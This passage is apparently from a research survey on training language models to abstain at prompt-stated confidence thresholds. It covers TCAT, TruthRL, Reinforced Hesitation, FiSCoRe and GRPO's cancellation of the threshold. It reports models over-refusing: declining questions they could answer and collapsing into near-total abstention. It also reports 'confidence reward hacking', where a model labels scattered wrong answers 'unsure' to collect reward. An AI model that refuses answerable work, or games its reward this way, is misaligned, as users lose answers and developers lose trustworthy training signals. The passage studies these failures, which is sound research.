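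Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusing is a general skill that carries over to new tasks. Later papers are more doubtful. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that refusal training struggles to generalize across subjects and models, and *KARL* (2026) adds that researchers have to prepare new labels for each model. Two other papers try to limit both excessive refusal and false answers. In *GRAIT* (2025), Zhu, Jiang and colleagues give more weight to refusal examples that teach the model to decline unknown questions without also pushing it to decline known ones. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs.

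These methods each train a model with one fixed boundary between answering and refusing. Cheng and colleagues also tried letting the user set that boundary in the prompt. They labeled the same questions at ten levels of strictness. At the loosest level, a question counted as known if at least one of the model's ten answers was correct, and at the strictest, all ten had to be. They then put a number in front of each question to indicate the level. "Your current knowledge expression confidence level is 0.1" meant the strictest standard and 1.0 the loosest, so the scale runs opposite to a threshold. One model trained on all the levels did about as well as models trained separately for each level, and slightly better on the combined share of correct answers and justified refusals. This shows that a single model can learn several boundaries and switch between them based on a number in the prompt.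 But every level in the test had also been in the training data, so the model might have learned each number separately without learning the scale that connects them.

### Building the targets for TCAT

Moon tested whether a trained model can follow thresholds that were not in its training data. The method, threshold-conditioned abstention tuning (TCAT), starts from the released OLMo 3 7B, the model whose decisions before tuning contradicted each other most often as the threshold changed. The training data come from 2,276 TriviaQA questions, with another 264 held back to check the training.

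The model first answered every question under an instruction never to abstain, and a grader marked about 53% of the answers correct. Moon then recalibrated the model's P(True) for each answer by grouping answers with similar P(True) and replacing each value with the share of its group that was correct. The method ensures that a higher P(True) never gets a lower estimate. Each question's estimate excluded its own grade.

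Every question then appeared in the training data four times, making 9,104 examples:

| Prompt | Target reply |
|---|---|
| Question only | The model's own answer |
| "Never abstain" | The model's own answer |
| Rule stated at t = 0.5 | Its own answer if the estimate is above 0.5, otherwise "I don't know" |
| Rule stated at t = 0.9 | Its own answer if the estimate is above 0.9, otherwise "I don't know" |

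The answers in TCAT's targets are the ones the model gave, even if they were wrong, so the targets mainly teach when to answer. R-Tuning supplied the correct answers, which can teach new facts along with the refusals. TCAT used the wording of Kalai's shorter 2026 rule and changed only the percentage.

Moon trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. The three training runs used the same data but different random seeds. The test set was the 1,000 TriviaQA and PopQA questions from the earlier diagnosis, and none of the training questions came from PopQA.

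### Thresholds absent from training

At the trained threshold of 50%, TCAT answered 31% of the test questions. At 60%, 75% and 90% it answered 4%, 1% and 0%. At the unseen threshold of 30%, it answered 17%.

That last figure breaks the rule, since a model should answer at 30% everything it answers at 50%, plus the questions in between. A model following the rule that produced the training targets would answer 36% of the test questions at a threshold of 50% and 68% at 30%. TCAT answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50% in all three runs. On average, it answered at least 14% of all test questions at 50% but declined those same questions at 30%. Over all six thresholds in the test, 14.6% of questions had a sequence of decisions that no fixed estimate could produce, so this reversal accounts for nearly all the violations.

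One possible reason is that 30% was outside the range of percentages in the model's training data. Its only training on thresholds below 50% used the "never abstain" instruction, which contains no percentage. The model still answered about 99% of questions under that instruction. It may have learned to be more cautious whenever the prompt contains a percentage, though less so when that percentage is 50%.

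The collapse between 50% and 75% may have a different cause. Among the training questions, 55.9% had an estimate above 0.5, but only 3.3%, or about 75 questions, had one above 0.9. A model could therefore match almost 97% of the targets at the 90% threshold by always replying "I don't know", without comparing any estimate with 0.9. The trained model had to generalize from one threshold that required choosing which questions to answer and another at which declining was nearly always correct. At 60% and 75%, it acted almost as if the prompt had said 90%.

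Results on the held-back questions support this explanation. Across the three runs, the model answered 38% to 44% of them at t = 0.5, where the targets were 44% to 60%, and 0% to 4% at t = 0.9, where the targets were 2%. It had roughly learned the two thresholds it was trained on. Moon suggests that it may have failed to interpolate between them.

At t = 0.75, TCAT earned 0.004 points per question, too little to distinguish from the score for never answering. Untrained OLMo 3 lost 0.23 points per question, so training removed the loss, but never answering would have done the same. TCAT also did no better at this threshold than the best of three methods that changed only the prompt. It declined about 95% of the questions that OLMo 3 could answer correctly and whose estimates were above 0.75, so it missed points it would have earned by following its own training rule.

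Its choices were still better than random. At t = 0.5 it earned about 0.07 points per question, which implies that roughly 60% of its answers were right, compared with about 35% when OLMo 3 has to answer every question.

It is less clear what the model learned about itself. As a control, Moon trained OLMo 3 on another model's estimates while keeping the number of answer targets at each threshold the same. This model chose which questions to answer just as well. TCAT also did no better than a policy that answered the questions other models tended to get right. Moon therefore calls what it learned a "difficulty prior", a sense of which questions are hard for models in general, rather than self-knowledge. Cheng and colleagues had found that using another model's labels did hurt. Llama 2's combined share of correct answers and justified refusals fell from 75% to 69% with Mistral's labels and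 to 62% with Baichuan's. But those labels also contained more refusals, which made the model more cautious. Moon's control removes that difference, so it is the better test, though it used a different model.

TCAT's training targets also relied on information that the trained model lacks when it responds. The targets came from P(True), which the model gives after reading a finished answer, while the trained model must choose between an answer and "I don't know" at the first word. For thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75, TCAT scored within 0.003 to 0.022 points per question of a rule based on an estimate made before answering. It fell further behind the rule based on P(True), by 0.033 to 0.068 points.

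On prompts without a threshold, there was no sign of the excessive refusal seen with earlier methods. Abstention on plain questions fell by 6.6 percentage points, and accuracy under "never abstain" rose slightly. This is probably because half of the training examples have no threshold and always call for an answer. Earlier refusal tuning did not separate prompts with a threshold from those without one, so its extra caution affected every prompt.

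### Four thresholds instead of two

After seeing these results, Moon trained a variant, TCAT-dense, with the rule stated at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The questions, estimates and other settings stayed the same. The table gives the share of test questions each model answered, with asterisks marking the thresholds used in its training. The "target rule" column gives the share of questions whose recalibrated P(True) exceeds t.

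| Threshold | Target rule | TCAT (mean of 3 runs) | TCAT-dense (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 17% | 64%* |
| 40% | 47% | not tested | 54% |
| 50% | 36% | 31%* | 27%* |
| 60% | 27% | 4% | 19% |
| 70% | 18% | not tested | 7%* |
| 75% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 80% | 9% | not tested | 2% |
| 90% | 1% | 0%* | 0%* |

Coverage now fell steadily as the threshold rose, including at the unseen thresholds. Only 0.1% of questions had inconsistent decisions, even though this test covered nine thresholds. The variant also scored clearly above the always-abstain baseline at two unseen thresholds, with 0.084 points per question at 40% and 0.048 at 60%. To score above the baseline at 60%, its answers there must have been right more than 60% of the time, so it was not simply moving between answering everything and answering nothing.

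The model still failed the test that Moon had fixed before the run. The test required the model's decisions at each unseen threshold to match the target rule for that threshold better than they matched the rule for the neighboring trained thresholds. They did not do so at any of the four unseen thresholds. At 75%, the model again scored no better than it would have by never answering.

In the table, TCAT-dense was more cautious from 50% upward than the rule it was trained on, which may explain why it failed. At 60% it answered 19% of questions, about what the rule would answer at 70%, so its decisions resembled the rule's at 70%. At 40% it narrowly missed the requirement, within the margin of error. A model that is consistently too cautious is much closer to compliance than one that reverses itself between 30% and 50%. It might even be fully compliant by Moon's definition, if its own estimates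 were lower than the recalibrated P(True). Moon also notes that compliance does not require agreement with the training rule. But for someone relying on the stated threshold, a model that treats 60% like 70% withholds answers it should have given.

Adding thresholds meant that the variant was trained on 50% more examples than TCAT. With one run, the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra thresholds from the effect of the extra training, or show how much the result would vary with another seed.

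### A better result on another model

Moon repeated the two-threshold training on Qwen2.5-7B, with one run and 500 test questions. At the unseen threshold of 75%, Qwen's score rose from −0.054 to +0.088 points per question, whereas OLMo 3 had done no better at that threshold than it would have by never answering. Qwen also scored 0.020 points higher when its training labels came from its own estimates rather than another model's, so it seems to have learned something about its own knowledge as well as about how hard questions are in general.

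Qwen could correctly answer more of the training questions than OLMo 3 (68% compared with 53%), and 29% of its targets at t = 0.9 were answers, compared with 3.3% for OLMo 3, so it could not fit those examples by always declining. On the held-back questions, it answered 66% at t = 0.5 and 22% at t = 0.9, close to the target rates of 60% and 26%. This is consistent with OLMo 3 having had too few answers to learn from at high thresholds. But the models differ in other ways too, and nobody has tested this explanation directly by retraining OLMo 3 on a set with more questions on which its confidence reaches 90%. A positive score at one unseen threshold is also weaker evidence that a model follows the stated threshold than results across a series of thresholds would be.

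The failure on OLMo 3 occurred with all three seeds. Their results agreed closely, and coverage at 30% was below coverage at 50% in each. Because the seeds shared the same questions, estimates and training settings, their agreement is little evidence of what another recipe would do. Moon trained adapters of a single design for one pass through a few thousand examples, and draws no conclusion about whether training in general can teach a model to follow thresholds. The runs are good evidence against expecting two thresholds to be enough. The evidence that more thresholds or a better-informed model would help is weaker, because it comes from single runs.

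### A request for brevity

Each of these models learned the threshold in one fixed wording. Moon then changed the wording for the trained OLMo 3 models. These are the shares of questions they answered:

| Instruction | Before training | TCAT, range of 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained wording, t = 0.75 | 38% | 1% |
| The same, with "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question | 97% | 93–94% |
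| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure…" | 93% | 30–47% |
| Lose 1 point for an error (t = 0.5) | 40% | 32–38% |
| Lose 3 points (t = 0.75) | 42% | 32–39% |
| Lose 4 points (t = 0.8) | 46% | 36–42% |

The request for brevity removed almost all of the learned abstention, even though it does not change the threshold or permit guessing. If accuracy stayed near 35%, answering 93% of questions at t = 0.75 would lose about 1.5 points per question. The four-threshold variant also answered 93% of questions when the same line was added. Training on more thresholds made the decisions more orderly within one wording, but it didn't protect them from a harmless addition to the prompt.

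The last three rows show a different weakness. When the rule was stated as penalties, the trained models behaved much like the untrained one and did not answer fewer questions as the penalty grew. Training had more effect with the plain-language version in the third row, where it cut coverage by about half or more. The training therefore carried over to some new wordings but hardly at all to others.

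*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar dependence on the prompt, without thresholds. Only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model's developers recommend always including the instruction in deployment. That would not have helped TCAT, because the prompt with the brevity line still contained the full threshold instruction. Training on varied wordings, some with unrelated requests about length or style, might make the behavior more robust, but Moon did not try it.

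## Reinforcement learning with one fixed penalty for errors

TCAT's training targets were decisions that Moon had worked out in advance. Reinforcement learning can instead score the decisions a model makes for itself. The simplest way is a three-valued reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. If λ stays the same throughout training, the best policy is to answer whenever q exceeds λ/(1+λ), whatever threshold the prompt gives. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for treating a 60% threshold differently from a 90% one, so it can't teach threshold compliance. Experiments with a fixed penalty can still show whether the penalty teaches a model which questions to decline, and whether a larger penalty produces about the right amount of extra caution.

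### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the first of the main experiments, was released in September 2025. It set λ to 1, which implies a threshold of 50%, and trained models with GRPO under this reward. For comparison, it also trained models under a binary reward that gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose GRPO samples two responses to a question, an abstention and a wrong answer. Under the binary reward both score −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-valued reward they score 0 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the pair is an abstention and a correct answer, the correct answer scores higher under both rewards. The binary reward therefore never gives an abstention a positive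 advantage, and in practice training with it soon eliminated almost all abstentions.

In larger groups, an abstention scores above average exactly when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below λ/(1+λ). With λ = 1, this happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, because the average score is then negative and an abstention scores 0. *TIAR* (2026) points out that TruthRL's reward fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the training questions are.

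Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). They did this both with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. These are the averages over the four sets for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 85% | 32% | 53% | 38% |
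| No documents, binary reward | 100% | 37% | 63% | 37% |
| No documents, three-valued reward | 52% | 31% | 21% | 60% |
| With documents, before training | 92% | 38% | 54% | 41% |
| With documents, binary reward | 100% | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| With documents, three-valued reward | 63% | 44% | 19% | 70% |

The three-valued reward works much better than refusing at random. With documents, the model trained on it got 44% right, whereas the model trained on the binary reward would have got about 33% right if it had randomly declined questions until it answered 63% of them. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern. Without documents, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27% to 59%, although its correct answers fell from 23% to 19% of all questions. On CRAG with documents, larger models gained less because they made fewer errors to begin with. The share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 19%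 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27% to 18% for Qwen2.5 32B.

The caution carried over less well to harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the trained Llama got 8% right and 16% wrong without documents, so it would have scored higher by never answering. Before training, however, it had got 65% wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its share of wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its correct answers rose slightly. A model trained with R-Tuning on the same CRAG questions abstained on 91% of the mathematics problems.

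Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 and concluded that 0 works best, but the best reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. They compared the models by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which is the score for a 50% threshold. With an error penalty of 1, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, the models abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions respectively, so abstention rose with the implied threshold, as predicted. When the models are rescored with the penalty for a 75% threshold, the one trained with +0.5 scores highest, at about +0.03 points per question, compared with −0.02 for 0 and −0.23 for −0.5.

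### Reinforced Hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of a model for each error penalty λ, a method called Reinforced Hesitation. They began by training Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about five to seven people, each either a knight who always tells the truth or a knave who always lies. The model had to work out who was which. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the group's scores.

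The copy trained with λ = 0 almost never abstained and solved 84% of the puzzles. The copy trained with λ = 1 answered about 80% of them, and about 95% of those answers were right. With λ = 10, the copy abstained on about 40%, and over 99% of its answers were right. With λ = 20, which implies a threshold of 95%, the copy abstained on every puzzle. The copies trained with intermediate penalties abstained mostly on the harder puzzles.

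Some of this caution was excessive. The λ = 1 model abstained 53% of the time on one puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved in 84% of attempts, although a penalty of 1 calls for an answer whenever the chance of success is above 50%. The limit on response length may be partly responsible. A response longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) counted as an error and incurred a further half penalty, and at the start 90% of responses to hard puzzles exceeded the limit. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions and found that 59% mentioned time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." The models had probably learned when to stop working as well as how likely they were to be right.

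The mathematics and medical experiments allow a closer check. For mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. For medicine, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of short exam questions, and tested it on both MedMCQA and MedQA, which consists of much longer clinical cases.

| λ | Implied threshold | MATH: coverage | Accuracy among answered | MedMCQA: coverage | Accuracy among answered | MedQA: coverage | Accuracy among answered |
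|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 94% | 93% | 54% | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 92% | 93% | 21% | 76% | 26% | 73% |
| 5 | 83% | 87% | 94% | 7% | 87% | 6% | 86% |
| 10 | 91% | 66% | 96% | under 1% | n/a | under 1% | n/a |

As the penalty rises, coverage falls in every column and accuracy among answered questions rises. The MedQA results are good evidence that the caution carries over to a new format within the same subject, since the models had not trained on clinical cases. However, the penalty can greatly reduce the number of correct answers. At λ = 5, the medical model gave about 6 correct answers per 100 MedMCQA questions.

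To test whether the models declined the right questions, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the λ = 0 model did on the questions each other model usually declined. On MATH, it solved only 34% of the problems that the λ = 1 model declined, compared with 88.5% overall. On MedMCQA, the corresponding figures were 38% and 50%. The gap necessarily narrows at high penalties, where the models decline almost every question. In every case they examined, answering the declined questions with the λ = 0 model would have lost points under the penalty used to train the model that declined them.

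The caution came from training rather than the prompt. The medical prompts stated the penalty, but before penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the model's abstention rate on MedMCQA from 6.6% to 5.9%.

### Passing a question between models

Models trained with different penalties can also form a *cascade*, in which the most cautious model gets the question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the next most cautious model, and so on until one of them answers.

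On the puzzles, a cascade from λ = 10 down to λ = 0 solved 88% with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. The λ = 0 model alone solved about 85%. On MATH, the full cascade got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong with 1.58 queries per problem. Taking the most common of four answers from the λ = 0 model did slightly better, with 90.2% right and 9.7% wrong, but used four queries per problem.

These cascades end with a model that almost never abstains, so they leave few questions unanswered but bring back many errors. Stopping the MATH cascade at λ = 1 uses abstention better. The shortened cascade got 88.5% of questions right, the same as the λ = 0 model alone, but got only 6.9% wrong, compared with that model's 11.4%, and left 4.6% unanswered.

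Asking the same model again after it abstains can also produce an answer, because its responses vary. With up to 64 attempts per puzzle, the λ = 1 model's correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its wrong answers also rose but stayed below 8%. A model therefore sometimes abstains on problems it can solve.

### One model for several penalties

With one model per penalty, letting users name any threshold would require a very large set of models. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore also trained a single Qwen3.5-4B on MATH with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Each prompt stated its penalty, and the reward applied it. This is close to a threshold-conditioned instruction, but the model has to work out the threshold from the penalty.

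Changing the stated penalty shifted the model's behavior in the right direction, but much less than training a separate model for each penalty, which had moved the abstention rate from 0.1% to 34%.

Mohamadi and colleagues explain this with the average penalty. If a model ignores the stated number, its expected reward over the whole of training is

share correct − 3.6 × share wrong,

because 3.6 is the average of the five penalties. Such a model would do best by behaving as if the threshold were always 78%, which is 3.6/4.6. To test this, they trained another model with the penalty fixed at 3.6. The two models' training curves were close, so the model with varying penalties had mostly learned a single compromise.

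Mohamadi and colleagues argue that small models lack the capacity to suit every attitude to risk at once, so each model learns only the trade-off set by its training penalty. Their main support is that, on the puzzles, no model trained with one penalty beat another under every penalty. But this would be true even with unlimited capacity, because training only with a penalty of 1 doesn't teach a model to act differently when the penalty is 10.

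The varying-penalty run is a more direct test, and they suggest a different cause for its result, which is that training tends to find simple solutions first. If so, a better training method might succeed with the same model. The weak response came from one run of one model. They selected the last checkpoint they considered, at step 150, so longer training might have strengthened the response. A revised reward has since produced a single model that follows many thresholds, which is further evidence against the capacity argument.

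Another possible reason is that a single model has only a weak incentive to learn to read the penalty. On MATH, using the λ = 2 model under all five penalties would earn an average of 0.654 points per question, while switching each time to the model trained for that penalty would earn 0.682. A single model that learned to read the penalty perfectly might therefore gain only about 0.03 points per question.

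### Other rewards for abstaining

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) presents FiSCoRe, a method that bases a reward on agreement between a model's own answers. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", where "unsure" counts as an abstention. A second model groups answers with the same meaning. "Sure" earns the reward if the answer's group contains at least five of the ten answers, and "unsure" earns it if the group is smaller. Correct answers earn a separate reward. The cutoff of five is another fixed threshold, but it applies to agreement, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times still earns the reward for being "sure".

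FiSCoRe outperformed R-Tuning on subjects absent from training. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and scored how well the model kept answering the questions it had known before training and declined the others. On ParaRel, FiSCoRe scored 74, below R-Tuning's 79. On TriviaQA, FiSCoRe scored 71 and R-Tuning 50, and FiSCoRe answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 26% for R-Tuning.

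Without the separate reward for correct answers, the model abstained on almost everything. It could earn the agreement reward by giving scattered wrong answers and labeling them "unsure". Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this kind of failure "confidence reward hacking".

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept the error penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r, which gives a threshold of (1+r)/2. Its MedMCQA results come from about 100 test questions, so small differences mean little.

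| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%, a range that includes its accuracy of about 47% when it can't abstain. Qwen's abstention rate rose more gradually. Its accuracy without abstaining is 67.5%, so it could expect to gain by answering every question even at the highest threshold.

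Open-ended mathematics problems caused the opposite difficulty, because Granite produced almost no sampled abstentions for GRPO to reinforce. It abstained on 0.03% of MATH problems before reinforcement learning, and on none after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, this version abstained on 39% of problems.

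This was probably not an improvement. The fine-tuned version answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, so 57% of its answers were correct. The version that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, and it scores higher at any threshold up to about 79%. Jha and colleagues also tried R-Tuning's approach, fine-tuning on "I don't know" only for questions the model had failed. That version did even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong, perhaps because about 60% of its responses were already abstentions before reinforcement learning began.

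### Collapse into constant abstention

Granite's 100% abstention is one of several cases in which a model learned to abstain too much. When Wei and colleagues ran TruthRL with a simple rule grading the answers instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. This was likely because the rule rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering earned less reward than it should have. *KARL* describes an "abstention trap" with TruthRL's reward, in which a model abstains too much early in training and never recovers.

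It is easier for a model to learn to abstain more often in general than to learn which questions to abstain on. If a model gets 40% of the training questions right and λ is 1, answering all of them loses an average of 0.2 points per question, so any shift toward abstaining raises the average score. As the model answers less often, it also samples fewer of the correct answers it needs to learn which questions are worth answering. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the group provides no training signal.

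The collapse isn't always permanent. During training on the puzzles, the λ = 10 model abstained on up to 97% of the easy ones around step 80, but later on only about 10%. With eight samples per puzzle and a 3% chance of answering each time, about a fifth of the groups would contain at least one answer, which may have been enough for the model to learn from.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a KL anchor, a common penalty for drifting away from the original model, may fail to pull a collapsing model back toward answering. In a simplified model that answers with probability p, the push from the reward and the pull from the anchor are both multiplied by p(1−p). This factor is 0.25 when p is one half but about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the anchor's pull weakens as the model stops answering.

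The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the decisions on different questions share a limited set of parameters. If each question had its own independent setting, the model would learn approximately the right threshold. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary language model, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered from the collapse, but this was observed in only one run.

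Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can erase the chosen penalty when answers are rare. Take a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The average score is −λ/8 and the spread is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

Dividing by the spread cancels out the penalty. If the single answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so the model learns as if λ were 1 and the threshold were 50%, even if the developers chose a penalty of 9 to set a 90% threshold. This division can't explain the collapse at λ = 20 on the puzzles, however, because Dr. GRPO omits it. Mohamadi and colleagues had also turned off the KL anchor.

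One proposed remedy is to adjust the reward for abstaining during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is less likely to get right. It lowers that reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions. This may prevent collapse, but each change in the reward moves the break-even point, so the finished model no longer corresponds to a single known threshold.

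## The first reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt, and why it failed

A model trained with a fixed penalty has no incentive to use the threshold in its prompt. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues tried to create one with a method they called Explicit Risk Thresholding. Each training prompt stated its own threshold, and the reward for that prompt used the matching penalty. The penalty for the same wrong answer could therefore range from almost nothing to dozens of points. A model that learned to maximize this reward would follow any threshold, but the trained model behaved much the same at all of them.

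Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of math problems with checkable answers. For each training example, they drew t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They took the prompt wording and the scores, including a penalty of t/(1−t) for an error, from the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. For comparison, they trained another model with the usual right-or-wrong reward.

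Drawing t evenly produces a skewed distribution of penalties. Half of the prompts have a penalty below 1, but one in ten has a penalty above 9 and one in a hundred has one above 99. The penalty grows so fast near t = 1 that its theoretical average is infinite. Any real run has a finite average, but rare, extreme thresholds contribute much of it.

### Four objectives, all missed

Wu and colleagues set four objectives for a single model that serves every threshold.

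| Objective | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive risk | The model changes how often it abstains when the user changes t, without retraining | Abstentions and wrong answers hardly depended on t |
| Accuracy preservation | At t = 0, the model gets at least as many questions right as one with ordinary training | It refused too much even at t = 0 and often fell below the ordinary model |
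| Hallucination reduction | As t rises, wrong answers become rarer and the ratio of correct to wrong answers rises | Wrong answers fell as training went on, but the ratio did not rise with t |
| Quantitative calibration | At least a share t of the answers given are correct, and less than a share t of the declined questions are ones the model would have got right at t = 0 | At t = 1, the model still gave some wrong answers |

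The ratio in the third row is a good test of whether the model declines the right questions, because random refusal leaves it unchanged. Wu and colleagues average correct and wrong answers over all thresholds, take the ratio, divide it by the ratio at t = 0, and report the logarithm. A model scores 0 if it ignores t, or if it abstains more at higher thresholds but picks the questions at random. Explicit Risk Thresholding scored close to 0.

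In the fourth row, the condition on declined questions guards against excessive caution. If a model declines 40 questions at t = 0.75 but would have answered 32 of them (80%) correctly, it declined too many. A model that never answers fails this condition at every threshold below its ordinary accuracy. The reported failure at t = 1 is less informative than the other three, because a model can pass there only by making no mistakes or giving no answers. The penalty is also undefined at t = 1, so the model never trained at that threshold.

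These experiments were preliminary. Wu and colleagues show results from six points in one short run, between training steps 10 and 60, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. A small response to t could go unnoticed in so little data, but a response as large as the rule requires would be visible.

They blamed the random thresholds for creating "a noisy optimization landscape" where the model struggles to learn one coherent strategy for the whole range. This is plausible, because the same guess at the same problem can be worth making under one threshold and a heavily penalized mistake under another. Until a model learned to connect that difference to the number in the prompt, the difference would act as noise in training. But they didn't test this explanation before moving on to models that state their confidence, with the threshold applied outside the model. They also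 trained most of those models with a different algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), so the better results that followed can't show whether the random thresholds, GRPO or something else caused the failure.

### How GRPO cancels the threshold

In October 2026, He and colleagues traced the failure to one step in GRPO, the division by the spread of a group's rewards. For a group of G responses to the same prompt, with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of response i is

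Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where R̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average of (Rⱼ − R̄)² over the group.

Suppose the responses in a group earn only two different rewards, a higher one H and a lower one L, and a share ρ of the responses earns H. The average is then L + ρ(H−L). Each response with the higher reward lies (1−ρ)(H−L) above the average, and each response with the lower reward lies ρ(H−L) below it. Squaring these distances and averaging them over the group gives

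σ² = ρ(1−ρ)²(H−L)² + (1−ρ)ρ²(H−L)² = ρ(1−ρ)(H−L)²,

so σ = (H−L)√(ρ(1−ρ)). Dividing each distance by σ gives the two advantages:

A_H = √((1−ρ)/ρ) and A_L = −√(ρ/(1−ρ)).

The gap H−L cancels. The threshold t affects the rewards only through the size of the penalty, which changes only this gap, so t cancels too. The advantages therefore depend only on how many responses received H and how many received L.

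Take a group of eight with four errors and four abstentions:

| | t = 0.1 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an error | −0.11 | −9 |
| Group average | −0.06 | −4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 4.5 |
| Advantage of an error and an abstention | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| The same without the division | −0.06 and +0.06 | −4.5 and +4.5 |

At t = 0.1, one correct answer makes up for nine errors, while at t = 0.9 it takes nine correct answers to make up for one error. With the division, the push toward abstaining is exactly the same in both cases. Without it, the push is 81 times as strong at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1.

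The size of the push matters so much, even though abstaining is better than being wrong at every threshold, because the model meets the same kind of question many times. Groups of samples that mix wrong answers with abstentions push it toward abstaining, and groups that mix correct answers with abstentions push it toward answering. The threshold should determine how much weight the first kind of group gets relative to the second.

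The simplest case is a group of two, with one answer and one abstention. Let q be the probability that the answer is correct. With the division, the answer's advantage is +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, so its average advantage is

q − (1−q) = 2q − 1.

This is positive whenever q is above 50%, whatever the prompt says. Without the division, the answer's advantage is +½ if it is correct and −t/(2(1−t)) if it is wrong, and the average is

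q/2 − (1−q) · t/(2(1−t)) = (q−t) / (2(1−t)).

This is positive exactly when q exceeds t, which is the break-even rule. For a question with q = 0.7, the average advantage of answering should be positive at t = 0.1 and negative at t = 0.9. It is +0.33 and −1 without the division, but +0.4 at both thresholds with it. In larger groups, the implied cutoff depends on the mix of responses, so it can differ from 50%, but it still doesn't depend on t as long as each group contains only two distinct reward values.

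The same algebra probably explains the excessive refusals at t = 0. When t is 0.01, the penalty for an error is about a hundredth of a point, so the model should guess at nearly everything. But in a group of four errors and four abstentions, the errors still get an advantage of −1. Training therefore discouraged guessing as strongly when the penalty was tiny as when it was large. This effect disappears only at exactly t = 0, where errors and abstentions both earn 0, and a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly 0.

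### Groups with one, two or three rewards

The proof covers only groups with two different rewards. Groups with a single reward provide no signal at all, but in a group with all three outcomes, the threshold survives the division. Take three correct answers, three errors and two abstentions:

| Advantage, with the division | t = 0.1 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.29 | +0.86 |
| Abstention | −0.64 | +0.64 |
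| Error | −0.86 | −1.29 |

Training makes the abstentions less likely at the low threshold and more likely at the high threshold. A model could learn to follow thresholds from enough groups like this one.

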